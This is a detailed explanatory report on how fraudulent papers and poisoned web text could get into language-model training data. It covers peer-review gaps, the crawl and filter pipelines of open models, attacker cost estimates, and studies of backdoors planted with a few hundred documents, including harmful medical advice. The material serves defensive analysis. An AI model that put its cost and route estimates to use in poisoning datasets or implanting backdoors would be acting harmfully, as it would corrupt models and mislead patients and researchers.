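Authors can avoid peer review by posting a preprint. At arXiv, the main preprint server for physics, mathematics and computer science, moderators check that a submission is on topic and looks like scholarship, but they don't assess its results. In January 2023 arXiv announced that authors must report any significant use of AI to generate text, remain responsible for everything in the paper, and may not list an AI system as an author. In October 2025 its computer science section stopped accepting review articles and position papers unless a journal or conference had already accepted them after peer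 review, because AI had made such papers easy to produce in bulk. This rule doesn't cover papers that report new results, so an author can still post one with fabricated results.

Journals have similar rules on disclosure. Kovac writes that *Nature* permits AI only "as a supporting technology". In August 2025, the Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), whose guidelines most publishers follow, made undisclosed AI use grounds for retraction. Few authors comply. Blake cites an analysis of 75,172 papers published since 2023 in which only about 0.1% disclosed any use of AI. Disclosure requirements also differ between fields and regions, and STM is consulting on a common standard. Even a good standard would only inform readers about honest authors, since somebody planting false findings has no reason to disclose AI use truthfully.

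Fake preprints can be hard to tell from real ones. Elle O'Brien, a data scientist at the University of Michigan, found a paper that cited her work and turned out to be a rewritten version of one of her own preprints. Its six authors didn't exist, although three of them had the same affiliations as O'Brien and her two co-authors, according to The Scientist's *Fake Authors, Real Citations*. *Citation Farming on ResearchGate* describes cruder fakes, uploaded by fake profiles under file names that differed only in a running number. Some of these papers had respectable-looking figures and tables, but their text was largely nonsense. A few of the uploaded papers also appeared in journals.

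Conferences review papers on a fixed timetable, and the results are mixed even at good ones. *HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) found about 300 papers with invented references at the ACL's conferences. Half were at EMNLP 2025, which had accepted more than 100 of them. For its 2026 conference, the ACL rejected many submissions after reviewers found references to papers that don't exist, and a final check of accepted papers found over 100 more. That check was worth doing, but it could only catch a fault that a computer can look up. The IEEE conferences that paper mills exploited had a more serious problem, because their local organisers often controlled the review.

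Hijacked journals do no real screening. A fraudster copies a genuine journal's name and identifying details, builds a matching website and charges authors to publish there. *Retraction Watch* keeps a public list of hijacked journals, and *Measuring Citations to Predatory Journals at Scale* (2026) took 455 entries from it in October 2026. Unlike a preprint, a paper planted in a hijacked journal appears to have passed peer review. But the site may vanish, and a database that checks the list can exclude the journal.

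### Complaints, investigations and retractions

Once a false paper is published, its removal usually depends on somebody complaining. Complaints come from readers, universities and other publishers, and some publishers monitor PubPeer for comments on their papers. At Springer Nature, the integrity team contacts the authors and sometimes their institutions, brings in outside experts if the data need checking, and advises the editor, who decides what to do. The process can be slow because authors get time to consult each other and reply at length.

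In the meantime the journal can warn readers with an editor's note or an expression of concern. Springer Nature adds an editor's note only to the web version of an article, and databases don't index it. An expression of concern is more formal, and PubMed, Scopus and Web of Science index it. A program reading a PDF that it downloaded before either notice appeared would miss both.

Springer Nature's data are consistent with the average delay of 34 months that Mo and colleagues report. Of its 1,462 retractions in 2025, 57% were for papers published before January 2024, at least a year earlier. Publishers have reasons besides fairness to go slowly. UKSG points out that people tend to see a retraction as a bad thing, so a publisher that thoroughly corrects its record can look worse than one that does nothing.

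Journals now retract about two in every 1,000 papers per year, according to Anton Sokolov, a doctoral student at Tallinn University of Technology who studies retractions, in an ERR report summarised by Daily Baltic. He says this rate measures "cleanup", not how much bad research remains. The rate is a tenth of Day's estimate of one suspect paper in 50. Sokolov also compiled nearly 15,000 retraction records in computer science. About seven in ten notices mentioned problems with peer review, while fewer than 2% of cases involved proven misconduct over authorship, because authorship is sold in private. Readers of a notice may therefore never learn that somebody bought the paper or who wanted its conclusion.

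False papers can reach doctors and officials before anyone retracts them. Retraction Watch's *Paper mill studies get cited by clinical guidelines, policy docs and more* (2026) describes an analysis, posted in August 2026, of nearly 2,000 papers with at least one author who claimed to belong to the Pharmakon Neuroscience Research Network, a paper mill. Patents, clinical guidelines and policy documents frequently cite its papers. Some of these citations may be passing mentions that didn't change a recommendation, but people trust these documents because experts are supposed to have checked the evidence.

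The analysis also suggests that a single mill can publish more than previously thought. *Beyond Retractions* (2026) describes the earlier count of only 120 papers, whose authors cited one another and thanked a funder that doesn't exist. Papers with the Pharmakon affiliation began to appear in 2019, so a total of nearly 2,000 would mean roughly 250 a year. That rate looked unprecedented when the known total was 120, though Pharmakon's papers didn't all support one claim.

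Retraction doesn't stop people from citing a paper either. *Citation Contamination by Paper Mill Articles in Systematic Reviews* (2025) found that systematic reviews, which gather and weigh all the research on a question, contained 124 citations of mill papers that journals had already retracted. Thirteen of these came more than 500 days after the retraction. A BMJ study identified 157 clinical guidelines contaminated by retracted studies, according to AusDoc's *Retracted studies ‘contaminate’ 157 clinical practice guidelines, BMJ study finds*. Its researchers estimate that each retracted study may influence three systematic reviews, each of which affects three guidelines. Deleting the original paper from a collection therefore doesn't remove its claim from other documents that repeat it.

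### Whether screening is improving

Publishers argue that the public sees only their failures, because the fakes they block before publication don't make news as retractions do. Chris Graf runs research integrity at Springer Nature and chairs the STM committee that commissioned the January 2026 report. He told Times Higher Education (*‘Unseen’ efforts to catch paper mill outputs bear fruit*, 2026) that his team had tripled in recent years, to 55 people. Some publishers employ more than 100. Graf hopes that publishers can stay ahead of AI-assisted fraud, partly by working with the makers of laboratory instruments so that journals can verify where an image came from.

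The investment is real, and there is some evidence that it has had an effect. Springer Nature retracted 2,923 papers in 2024, equal to 0.6% of that year's output as *Putting Integrity at the Heart of Springer Nature* calculates it, and half as many in 2025. The total alone means little, because it depends on how many old papers the company chose to investigate. The figures for recent papers are more useful:

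| Year of retraction | Submissions received | Articles published | All retractions | Retractions of papers less than two years old |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Over 2.3 million | Over 482,000 | 2,923 | 1,126 |
| 2025 | Over 3.1 million | 539,000 | 1,462 | 628 |

Retractions of papers less than two years old fell by 44%, while submissions rose by about a third. The long delay before most retractions doesn't explain the fall, because both years use a window of the same length. Possible explanations include better screening, a large batch of cases that happened to end in 2024, and fakes that have become harder to recognise now that AI writes them. Two years of data from one company are not enough to tell these explanations apart.

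The number of manuscripts the STM Integrity Hub intercepts hasn't grown with the number it screens. The share of biomedical papers with invented references rose about tenfold between 2023 and early 2026, even though software can look up most references. STM acknowledges in its report that the Hub reaches a "limited proportion" of the world's thousands of publishers.

A better test would be to send publishers a known number of fabricated manuscripts and count how many get through. That would waste reviewers' time and require their employers' consent, but companies routinely test their computer security in a similar way. Until somebody does it, the fairest conclusion is that large publishers have made it harder to get a careless fake into their own journals. This hinders someone trying to influence AI models only if the models depend on those journals. A manuscript that Springer Nature rejects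 can be on a preprint server within days, with the same title, data and conclusion.

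## How papers reach training data

A model learns from a paper posted online only if a developer collects the file and keeps it. Developers of open models, who publish or describe their training data in detail, get papers mainly by downloading whole archives and by using crawlers, programs that follow links across the web and save what they find.

### Archives, crawls and licences

Model developers can collect papers in bulk from archives. *K2-V2* (2025), the technical report on one open model, lists as sources arXiv, PubMed Central, PubMed's abstracts, S2ORC (a large collection of machine-readable papers) and the philosophy collection PhilPapers. The K2-V2 team got arXiv's papers from its official bulk download, which would have included any false preprint on the server at the time.

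Most other training text comes from Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages that a small nonprofit has been building since 2008. *Training Data for the Price of a Sandwich* (Baack, 2024) quotes Common Crawl's main crawl engineer as calling the part of the web it covers "very, very small". Common Crawl still supplied 76% of the pretraining text for Olmo 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2).

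Ai2 also runs its own crawler, which focuses on academic sites and paper repositories. According to *Olmo 3* (2025), it had collected 238 million PDFs by December 2024. It skips sites that disallow crawlers and doesn't bypass paywalls. Skipping paywalled papers could help someone planting false ones, because a preprint is free to read while the journal article that refutes it may not be.

Developers can license paywalled papers from publishers. Informa, which owns the publisher Taylor & Francis, announced such a deal with Microsoft in 2024. A licensed archive may include fraudulent papers, but the publisher knows which papers it has retracted, and a contract could require it to share that information.

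ArXiv's moderators don't check results, and peer reviewers have let through thousands of paper-mill products. In the supplement to *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, Alber and colleagues rated each part of The Pile by how easily an outsider could add misinformation. They called Common Crawl "vulnerable" but PubMed Central, PubMed's abstracts and arXiv "stable", on the grounds that reviewers or moderators check what goes in.

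### What closed developers disclose

The companies behind the leading chatbots reveal much less. A California law, AB 2013, now requires developers to publish a summary of their training data, but the law firm Goodwin (2026) found that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic identifies specific datasets in its summary. OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* lists broad categories such as public data, data from partners and synthetic data.

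The European Union's AI Act also requires a summary of training data. OpenAI's summary for GPT-6 Astra names Common Crawl among its public datasets and describes the others in general terms, such as "scientific and technical content", so it is not clear whether they include PubMed Central or arXiv.

When enforcement of the EU rule began on August 2, 2026, the AI Accountability Lab in Dublin had assessed 39 public summaries and counted 20 as missing (*Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing*). It has since found 80 summaries, and criticises them as vague and incomplete in *GPAI Training Transparency*. Closed developers may screen papers more strictly than open ones, but outsiders can't check, so almost everything known about filtering comes from open models.

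### From a PDF to training text

*Olmo 3* gives the number of PDFs left after each step:

| Step | PDFs left |
|---|---|
| Crawling | 238 million |
| Language and spam checks, text extraction | 160 million |
| Removing near-duplicates | 156 million |
| Removing documents with private information | 148 million |
| Removing remaining non-English text and documents full of tables or numbers | 108 million |
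| Sampling for the final mix | 83.8 million |

A model called olmOCR converts each page to plain text. To find near-duplicates, the team used MinHash, which reduces each document to a short set of fingerprints. Software can use these to pick out documents that are at least about 75% alike without comparing every pair in full. This would stop an attacker who posted the same paper 250 times, but not one who posted 250 differently worded papers making the same claim.

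About 35% of the PDFs ended up in the final mix, where they made up 13.6% of the tokens. A typical research paper in English probably had a better chance of inclusion, since many of the discarded files were in other languages, spam or badly extracted. None of these steps involves checking whether a journal has retracted the paper. *Data Darwinism Part I* (2026) describes another team's filters, which similarly remove scientific PDFs that are very small, mostly garbled or not in English.

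Cleaning can also remove evidence of fraud, because duplicated images and invented references are among the best signs of a fake paper. The K2-V2 team removed figures and reference lists from arXiv papers. Gracia (2026), in *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data*, found that only 3 of 3,001 papers checked in peS2o, the scientific part of Ai2's earlier Dolma corpus, still had a reference list. A developer who wanted to look for these signs would have to go back to the original files.

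Developers can also use a paper more than once. Ai2 had 21.4 billion tokens of arXiv text and trained Olmo 3 on 50.8 billion, so it used each paper more than twice on average. The arXiv collection ended in April 2023, more than two and a half years before the model's release, and the PDF crawl ended about a year before the release, so an attacker would have to plant papers well in advance. But retractions are slow, so many false papers from the last few years before a cutoff will still look valid when developers collect them.

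### Why quality filters miss false claims

Developers usually also score each web page with a small model called a quality classifier. Ai2 trained its classifier to distinguish ordinary web text from examples of good writing, which were mostly chatbot conversations, instructions with answers, and simple explanations from Reddit. Developers can then drop the lowest-scoring pages and repeat the highest-scoring ones, which Ai2 did up to seven times. The classifier cannot check claims against evidence, so a well-written false explanation can score as highly as a true one.

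Other classifiers estimate how educational a page is on a scale from 0 to 5. In *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026) had a language model rewrite 100,000 web documents in the style of Wikipedia, with instructions to keep the information the same, and scored both versions with three such classifiers. The average score rose from about 1.2 to between 1.5 and 1.6, and 5% to 7% of the documents passed a commonly used cutoff only after the rewrite. Pages about science were already among the highest scoring before the rewrite. A fraudulent paper posted as a web page would start with an advantage because it is about science and already has a formal style.

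*Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025) found that these filters improve models mainly by removing bad text, rather than by selecting text that closely resembles the good examples. That works against spam and gibberish, but the filters were not designed to check facts, so a competent fake paper can pass through them.

Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Anti-AI in the Wild*, tested filters on deliberately faulty material. Some website owners who object to AI companies' crawlers use a service that sends the crawlers plausible but faulty text and code. The researchers checked a sample by hand and found errors in 66.5% of the code documents and 69.6% of the text documents. A published filter for code accepted 93.6% of the service's code, compared with 95.0% of code from real software projects. Filtering reduced the share of faulty code documents only from 66.5% to 65.2%.

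The results for text varied much more. Three published sets of filters kept 0.1%, 13.0% and 50.8% of the false text. One formatting rule caused most of the rejections, and it removed genuine technical documentation at an even higher rate. One quality classifier, applied on its own, scored 42.6% of the false text above its cutoff, compared with 11.2% of real English web pages. The filters therefore removed a lot of false text for reasons unrelated to its accuracy.

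### Rewriting by language models

Some developers have a language model rewrite papers before training. *daVinci-LLM* (2026) describes a scientific corpus built this way from sources including PubMed and arXiv. One model cleans up each paper, and then a model expands it to make expert writing easier to learn from. One version of the expanded papers came to about 290 billion tokens. If a paper's finding is false, the expanded version could explain that finding more clearly and at greater length than the original.

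In Graf and colleagues' rewriting test, about two-thirds of the belief claims survived. These claims were short additions to pages about something else. A paper's main finding would probably survive more often, because a faithful paraphrase has to include it.

Evidence is mixed on whether synthetic text makes models less accurate. *Synthetic bootstrapped pretraining* (2025) found factual errors in 15.1% of the documents generated by a model trained on a smaller corpus, and in 8.7% with a larger one. Both rates were higher than for real text, though the model was writing new documents rather than paraphrasing. In *Recycling the Web* (2025), adding rewritten web pages to the training data raised a 7-billion-parameter model's score on a test of truthfulness from 23.4% to 26.6%. Neither result shows whether a rewriting model would correct a false finding in a paper.

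### The odds for comments and adverts

The most complete estimate of how often planted text gets through all these steps is Graf and colleagues' figure of about 0.13% for web comments. They searched 181,857 pages from Common Crawl and found comment sections on 3.4%. To avoid posting poison on real websites, they replaced existing comments in saved copies of the pages, then processed the copies with tools that Ai2 uses. Text extraction kept 71.9% of the planted comments. Of the pages that remained, 28.8% passed general rules on features such as length and repetition, 40.4% of those passed the language filters, and 47.1% of those passed the quality classifier:

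P(included) = 0.034 × 0.719 × (0.288 × 0.404 × 0.471) = 0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013

The earlier figure of roughly 190,000 attempts for 250 poisoned documents uses this rate. Most of those attempts would be on pages with nowhere to comment, though, so the attacker would post only about 6,300 comments (250 / (0.719 × 0.055)). This assumes that every page with comments accepts new ones, but fewer than a quarter of them allowed posting without an account, and some sites may block automated posts.

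The comment's wording made little difference to whether a page passed the filters. Pages passed 7.2% of the time with their original comments and 5.5% with planted ones, and repeatedly revising the planted text did not significantly improve the pass rate. The rest of the page mattered more, and a paper's author, unlike a commenter, controls that text.

Adverts failed as a route into training data. Graf and colleagues examined more than a million advertising slots in Common Crawl and found no text adverts, because adverts load only when a browser runs the page's code. When they ran the code on 10,000 pages, most of the adverts appeared in separate frames that a crawler doesn't read as part of the page, and none of the text the crawler could read came from an advertiser.

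### The odds for a paper

For a paper in an open archive, the formula would be

P(included) = P(archive accepts it) × P(developer collects it) × P(it survives processing)

Nobody appears to have measured all three for planted papers. The first is probably high for a preprint that looks like ordinary research. The second should be close to 1 if the developer downloads the whole archive after the paper appears, but it is unknown if the developer uses a crawler. Ai2's figure of 35% is a rough guide to the third.

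Gracia's study comes closest to measuring the whole path. It searched the peS2o corpus by title and year for 38,422 papers that journals had retracted before December 2022, and found about 12,229 of them (32%). In health and biology, the share was 48%. For 79% of a checked sample, nothing in the corpus mentioned the retraction. This information is easy to find, since the research index OpenAlex flagged 392 of 397 retracted papers in a separate sample.

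Retraction notices cited a paper mill or manipulated peer review for 22% of the matches, or about 2,700 papers, though these papers don't all support the same claim.

The 32% figure is an estimate. The first check of the matching method failed, but 145 of 150 matches were correct in a second, larger check. A single AI model did the checking. Retracted papers may differ from false papers that nobody has caught. Ai2 has also since replaced peS2o with its own crawl. Still, the rate is about eight times the 4% chance that a posted comment gets through.

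An attack costs more if only some of the papers reach training data. The earlier estimate of about $750,000 for 250 journal papers from a paper mill assumed that all of them would. At a rate of 32%, an attacker would need about 790 papers, costing $2.4 million. At the 48% rate for health and biology, the attacker would need about 525, costing $1.6 million.

Text that enters a training corpus may not affect the model. Gracia also tested a model trained on European laws, many in versions that still contained errors the EU had officially corrected. The model was no more likely than its base model to prefer the errors.

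### "Vegetative electron microscopy"

One scientific error seems to have passed from papers into models. In November 2022 a Russian chemist using a pseudonym pointed out on PubPeer that a published paper mentioned "vegetative electron microscopy", which doesn't exist. The paper matched an authorship advert on Telegram, and the journal retracted it in 2024, according to Retraction Watch's *As a nonsense phrase of shady provenance makes the rounds*. When the phrase appeared in another paper, Elsevier at first defended it as short for "electron microscopy of vegetative structures", but later issued a correction.

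*A weird phrase is plaguing scientific papers* (Snoswell, Witzenberger and El Masri, 2025) traces the phrase "vegetative electron microscopy" to two unrelated mistakes. Two papers from the 1950s were printed in columns, and when someone digitised them, the software joined "vegetative" in one column to "electron" in the next. In 2017 and 2019 the phrase appeared in two Iranian papers, probably through mistranslation, since the Farsi words for "vegetative" and "scanning" differ by a single dot. By April 2025 Google Scholar listed 22 papers that used the phrase.

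To find out which models had learned the phrase, the researchers gave them passages from the original papers to complete. GPT-3 consistently produced "vegetative electron microscopy", while the older models GPT-2 and BERT did not. The phrase also persisted in GPT-4o and Claude 3.5. Based on what is known about each model's training data, Snoswell and colleagues concluded that Common Crawl was the most likely source. Witzenberger told Freethink, in *AI thinks “vegetative electron microscopy” is real*, that the difference between GPT-3 and older models shows roughly when the phrase entered the training data.

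The researchers couldn't inspect GPT-3's training data, so they could only infer how the phrase reached the model. The passages they used as prompts also made the phrase more likely to appear than an ordinary question would. A model that repeats a wrong term doesn't necessarily present a false finding as true. But when OpenAI published GPT-3 in 2020, the only known sources of the phrase were the two badly digitised papers and the two from Iran. Unless other copies were already on the web, GPT-3 learned it from at most a handful of documents.

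## How few poisoned documents can change a model

GPT-3 may have learned "vegetative electron microscopy" from a handful of documents, but until recently most research on poisoning assumed that an attacker had to control a fixed share of a model's training data, which would make attacks harder as developers train on more text. Experiments since 2025 suggest that for backdoors, the number of poisoned documents matters much more than their share. This is less clear for false scientific claims, because other papers can contradict them.

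### The fixed-share assumption

Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, showed that outsiders could reliably get malicious examples into the huge datasets that developers build from the web. They examined 10 popular datasets and found two methods, both of which work because many of these datasets are not fixed files. In one, the attacker changes a page shortly before an archive takes its scheduled copy. As a defense, the researchers suggested that archives copy pages in a random order, or hold back new edits until moderators have had time to reverse bad ones. At the time they knew of no real attack on such a dataset.

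They also estimated that an attacker could alter at least 6.5% of English Wikipedia in time for the changes to appear in its regular public copies. Wikipedia made up 4.3% of the training data for Ai2's original OLMo models, so Zhang and colleagues calculated that such an attacker would control nearly 0.3% of the total. In their experiments, they let the attacker control 0.1% of the training data, or a billion tokens in every trillion.

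To find the minimum poison rate, Zhang and colleagues tested lower rates of the backdoor that produced gibberish, which they chose because it was their most potent attack. It worked about as well at 0.01% as at 0.1%, and at 0.001% its effect was still clear after the training that turned the models into chatbots. They tested false beliefs only at 0.1%, so the 0.001% result doesn't show how much poisoned text it takes to instill a false belief.

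Their experiments also couldn't show whether it was the share or the number of poisoned documents that mattered. They trained every model on the same 100 billion tokens, so the number fell whenever the share did.

### 250 documents

To separate the two, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, kept the number of poisoned documents the same while increasing the amount of clean text. The team came mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, giving each about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for making the best use of a fixed amount of computing. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on twice that much text.

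That made eight combinations of model size and training data. Souly and colleagues trained each with 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, scattered at random through the training text, and ran each setup with three random seeds, which gave 72 models. The poisoned documents taught the model to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. They picked this behaviour because they could measure it during pretraining, without first turning the model into a chatbot.

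They measured it with perplexity, which is higher when a text is harder to predict:

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) × Σ log p(token | earlier tokens))

where n is the number of tokens in the text and the sum runs over all of them. A perplexity of 20 means that, on average, each token was about as hard to predict as a choice among 20 equally likely ones. The team had each model continue 300 test prompts, with and without the trigger, and compared the perplexity of the results. They counted a rise of more than 50 as a success, because at that point the text was noticeably degraded.

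With 250 poisoned documents, the rise exceeded 200 in models of every size. With 100 documents, the attack failed. The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so it is possible to compare the 250 that worked with the number an attacker would need for Zhang and colleagues' 0.1%:

| Model size (parameters) | Training tokens | Share made up by 250 documents | Documents needed for 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
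| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | About 7,100 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.0011% | About 24,000 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | About 83,000 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | About 155,000 |

The largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, yet the same 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor in either. The backdoor also appeared at a similar stage of training across model sizes, after a similar number of poisoned documents. Souly and colleagues point out that larger models learn from fewer examples, which could make up for the extra clean text.

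These results are roughly consistent with Zhang and colleagues' minimum. Poisoning 0.001% of their 100 billion tokens (1 million tokens) worked, but poisoning 0.0001% (100,000 tokens) had no clear effect. Souly and colleagues' 250 documents contain 420,000 tokens, and their 100 documents contain 168,000. The threshold for a gibberish backdoor therefore seems to be in the low hundreds of thousands of tokens, although the two teams wrote their poison in different formats, and the number of documents may matter more than the number of tokens.

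### How well the backdoors last

Souly and colleagues also tested a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German. To save computing, they started from a half-trained copy of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, and continued its training on mixtures containing between 0.1% and 5% poison. Again, whether the backdoor worked depended mainly on how many poisoned samples the model had seen.

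The number of poisoned samples needed depended partly on how they were arranged. Models train in steps, and at each step the software adjusts the parameters to fit one batch of text. When a large part of a batch was poisoned, the model needed more poisoned samples in total, perhaps because it needs a certain number of separate adjustments to learn the behaviour. When batches were entirely poisoned, a strong backdoor took four of them, or about 4,100 samples. The figure of 250 therefore doesn't apply to every backdoor or every way of mixing the data. Developers shuffle their training text, which would spread planted papers thinly and so probably favour the attacker.

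Further training on clean text slowly weakened the German backdoor. Souly and colleagues waited until the trigger worked almost every time, then continued training without poison for at least 1,700 steps. The success rate fell in every case, by an amount that depended on how they had mixed in the poison, but they tested too few mixtures, only three, to explain why. In another run, they gave the model only five poisoned batches near the end of a schedule of 143,000. The success rate then fell quickly at first and more slowly later, so the backdoor still worked some of the time when training ended.

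It is uncertain whether such backdoors reach the public. Souly and colleagues report in an appendix that their pretraining backdoors did not survive the later training that makes a model into an assistant. Zhang and colleagues found that their gibberish backdoor did. Both teams used smaller models and simpler training than the leading companies use, so neither result shows whether a backdoor would survive in a commercial chatbot. Souly and colleagues say they have not shown a complete attack.

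The researchers found the same pattern in fine-tuning. They trained Llama 3.1, an open model with 8 billion parameters, to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present. Increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 barely changed how many poisoned ones the attack needed. The same was true of GPT-3.5, which they fine-tuned through OpenAI's public service.

### Medical misinformation at 0.001%

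Gibberish would be no use to someone who wants a chatbot to recommend a drug. An earlier study, *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, came much closer to testing the effect of false papers. Alber and colleagues had GPT-3.5 write 50,000 articles that gave harmful medical advice in the style of research papers. The articles averaged 600 tokens each and cost less than $100 in total.

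The main experiments covered general medicine, medications and neurosurgery. In each field the researchers poisoned some topics and left others alone for comparison. They trained one clean model and six poisoned ones, all with 1.3 billion parameters. Each model trained on 31.4 billion tokens from The Pile, but for the poisoned models the training software replaced 0.5% or 1% of the text with the false articles. The researchers then tested misinformation about vaccines at much lower rates to find out how little would have an effect. They also trained models with 4 billion parameters on 104.7 billion tokens.

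To measure harm, Alber and colleagues had clean and poisoned models continue short openings, such as the name of a condition followed by "treatment" or "risks". They then read hundreds of the resulting passages to judge whether the advice could hurt a patient. The poisoned models gave more harmful answers about the topics the false articles targeted. They also gave more harmful answers about other medical topics, according to Kowatek's *It’s remarkably easy to inject new medical misinformation into LLMs*, a partial repost of an Ars Technica report.

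Secondary accounts disagree about what happened at the lowest rate, 0.001%. Futurism's *Poison the AI Well* gives a 4.8% increase in harmful content after the researchers replaced 1 million of 100 billion tokens, which took 2,000 articles and cost $5. Kowatek gives a figure of more than 7% of answers. The amounts of training text suggest that these figures describe different models:

| Reported result | Account | Model it probably describes | Amount of poison |
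|---|---|---|---|
| 4.8% increase in harmful content | Futurism | 4 billion parameters | 0.001%, about 1 million tokens |
| Over 7% of answers harmful | Kowatek | 1.3 billion parameters | 0.001%, about 314,000 tokens |
| Over 10% of answers wrong | Kowatek | 1.3 billion parameters | 0.01%, about 3.1 million tokens |
| 40,000 articles, costing under $100 | Kowatek | Llama 2, 70 billion parameters | 0.001%, an estimate and not an experiment |

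Only the 4-billion-parameter models were trained on about 100 billion tokens, so the match in the first row is fairly certain. Matching the 7% and 10% figures to the smaller model is a guess. The figures also measure different things. Clean models sometimes give harmful advice too, so a model that gives it in 7% of its answers may be only slightly worse than a clean one.

A review of AI in medicine, *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, repeats the 4.8% figure but says the harmful answers came in response to "adversarial prompts". But the prompt openings listed in Alber and colleagues' supplement are ordinary phrases that any patient might type. That makes the result more worrying, because nobody would have to trick the model into giving bad advice.

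The poisoned models did about as well as clean ones on five medical benchmarks and on two tests of general language ability, LAMBADA and HellaSwag. The medical tests probably missed the problem for several reasons. They cover a wide range of medicine, while the poison concerned a limited set of topics, so few questions would have touched on it. They are also multiple choice, so a model can drift towards harmful advice without losing marks if it still ranks the right answer first. One of them, PubMedQA, supplies a research abstract with each question, so a model can answer without relying on what it learned in training. Models this small also probably do little better than guessing on medical exams, which leaves their scores little room to fall.

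### Does the number or the share matter for false claims?

Alber and colleagues' estimate for Llama 2 assumes that an attack's success depends on the share of the training data that is poisoned. Llama 2 was trained on 2 trillion tokens, about 20 times as many as their 4-billion-parameter models, so they multiplied 2,000 articles by 20 to get 40,000. If false medical claims worked like Souly and colleagues' trigger, 2,000 articles might be enough for Llama 2 as well.

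The experiments don't show which of these possibilities is right. If the 7% figure belongs to the smaller model, about 520 false articles were enough to produce it (314,000 tokens at 600 tokens per article). The larger model was trained on nearly four times as many and apparently wasn't affected more strongly, which would be odd if only the number mattered. But this is weak evidence, because one figure is a share of answers and the other is an increase.

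At The Pile's scale, one person could produce 2,000 short articles, or even 40,000 if they can be web pages. If they had to be journal papers, 40,000 would cost about $120 million at the paper-mill prices used earlier. Publishing them over about two years would mean placing more papers each month than the total number of paper-mill conference papers the IEEE has retracted.

Other kinds of damage do seem to depend on the share. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, measured how much worse a model gets at predicting ordinary clean text when part of its training data is corrupted. They found approximately

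Δ ≈ C × εᵃ

where Δ is the relative increase in perplexity compared with a clean model, ε is the poison rate, and C and a are constants fitted to the results. Simple theory predicts an exponent of 2. A clean model sits at the bottom of a valley, where a small push in any direction barely raises its error, so halving the poison rate should cut the damage to a quarter. The exponents that Halder and colleagues measured weren't whole numbers, and they changed with the size of the model and the length of its training. They attribute this to rare examples, which carry much of what a model learns and which poison can therefore distort more easily.

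Halder and colleagues' formula is useful here because it describes a gradual effect, and belief shifts look gradual too. The preferences that Graf and colleagues planted without a trigger grew steadily stronger as they raised the poison rate. A backdoor, by contrast, tends to appear suddenly once there is enough poison. Halder and colleagues didn't test backdoors, and they used more poison than an attacker would need for one.

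### Harder behaviours need more poison

Even for backdoors, 250 documents may be close to the minimum. *SilentCall* (2026) describes 161 attempts to fine-tune a 4-billion-parameter model so that a trigger would make it take a hidden action. As in Souly and colleagues' tests, success depended on the number of poisoned examples, not their share of the data. No attempt with fewer than 750 poisoned examples succeeded, even when they made up 49% of the data, and success became common only from about 1,000. Near the threshold, the outcome depended on the random seed, so an attacker using just enough examples couldn't count on success.

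Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, found that a more complicated backdoor grew stronger with model size. But its success rate in their largest model fell from 20% to 1.4% when they cut the poison from 0.1% of the training text to 2,500 documents. They ran the experiment only once at each of the lower rates, so the exact figure is unreliable. Even so, a behaviour that barely works after 2,500 documents plainly needs far more of them than gibberish does. Souly and colleagues had left open whether more complex behaviours need more documents, and these results suggest that they do.

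A false scientific claim is more complicated than gibberish in at least one way. A model with a gibberish backdoor only has to recognise one phrase, while a model repeating a false claim has to recognise that many differently worded questions concern that claim and answer them coherently.

### When clean data strengthens poison

Souly and colleagues found that clean data hardly weakened a backdoor. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found that clean data can even create one. In their main experiment, they told a model with 8 billion parameters to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers in reply to requests that mentioned a particular first name. They then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the model on these lists, which contained no German.

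The new copy never answered in German when trained on the poisoned number lists alone. When Clarke and colleagues added 100,000 ordinary lists, from requests that didn't mention that name, it answered in German 72% of the time when a user mentioned the name and never otherwise. Training longer on only the poisoned lists had no such effect, and using 20 times as many of them produced German in at most 4% of answers. With the total fixed at 30,000 lists, the effect was strongest when 30% were poisoned and disappeared when all or none were.

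This probably happens because the poisoned examples are ambiguous. The name and the number task always appear together, so the examples don't establish which one goes with speaking German. The model mostly links German to the task, which is more prominent, and it doesn't speak German in ordinary conversation because nobody is asking for number lists. The clean examples contain the same task without German, which rules out the task and leaves the name as the cue.

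Clarke and colleagues express this as a simple statistical model, in which the fraction of the hidden behaviour that the trigger brings out is

L = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q × n_c))

n_p and n_c are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and q measures how closely the clean examples resemble the poisoned ones, from 0 to 1. The constants a and c represent how strongly training resists linking the behaviour to the task and to the trigger. With a = 50 and c = 1,500, 5,000 poisoned examples alone give L ≈ 0.03. Adding 100,000 closely matched clean examples raises L to 0.76, while adding 100,000 unrelated ones leaves it at 0.03. These values are close to the measured 0% and 72%, but Clarke and colleagues chose the constants to illustrate the idea, so the match doesn't confirm it. The formula also doesn't explain why one model learned the behaviour from 50,000 poisoned examples without any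 clean ones.

The effect isn't limited to German or to hidden signals in numbers:

| Poisoned examples | Behaviour measured when the trigger is present | Poison alone | With matching clean data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outdated names for birds | Answering like someone from the 19th century | 8.1% | 71.9% |
| Answers that cheat on a task's grading | Harmful or hostile answers to unrelated questions | 6.7% | 15.7% |
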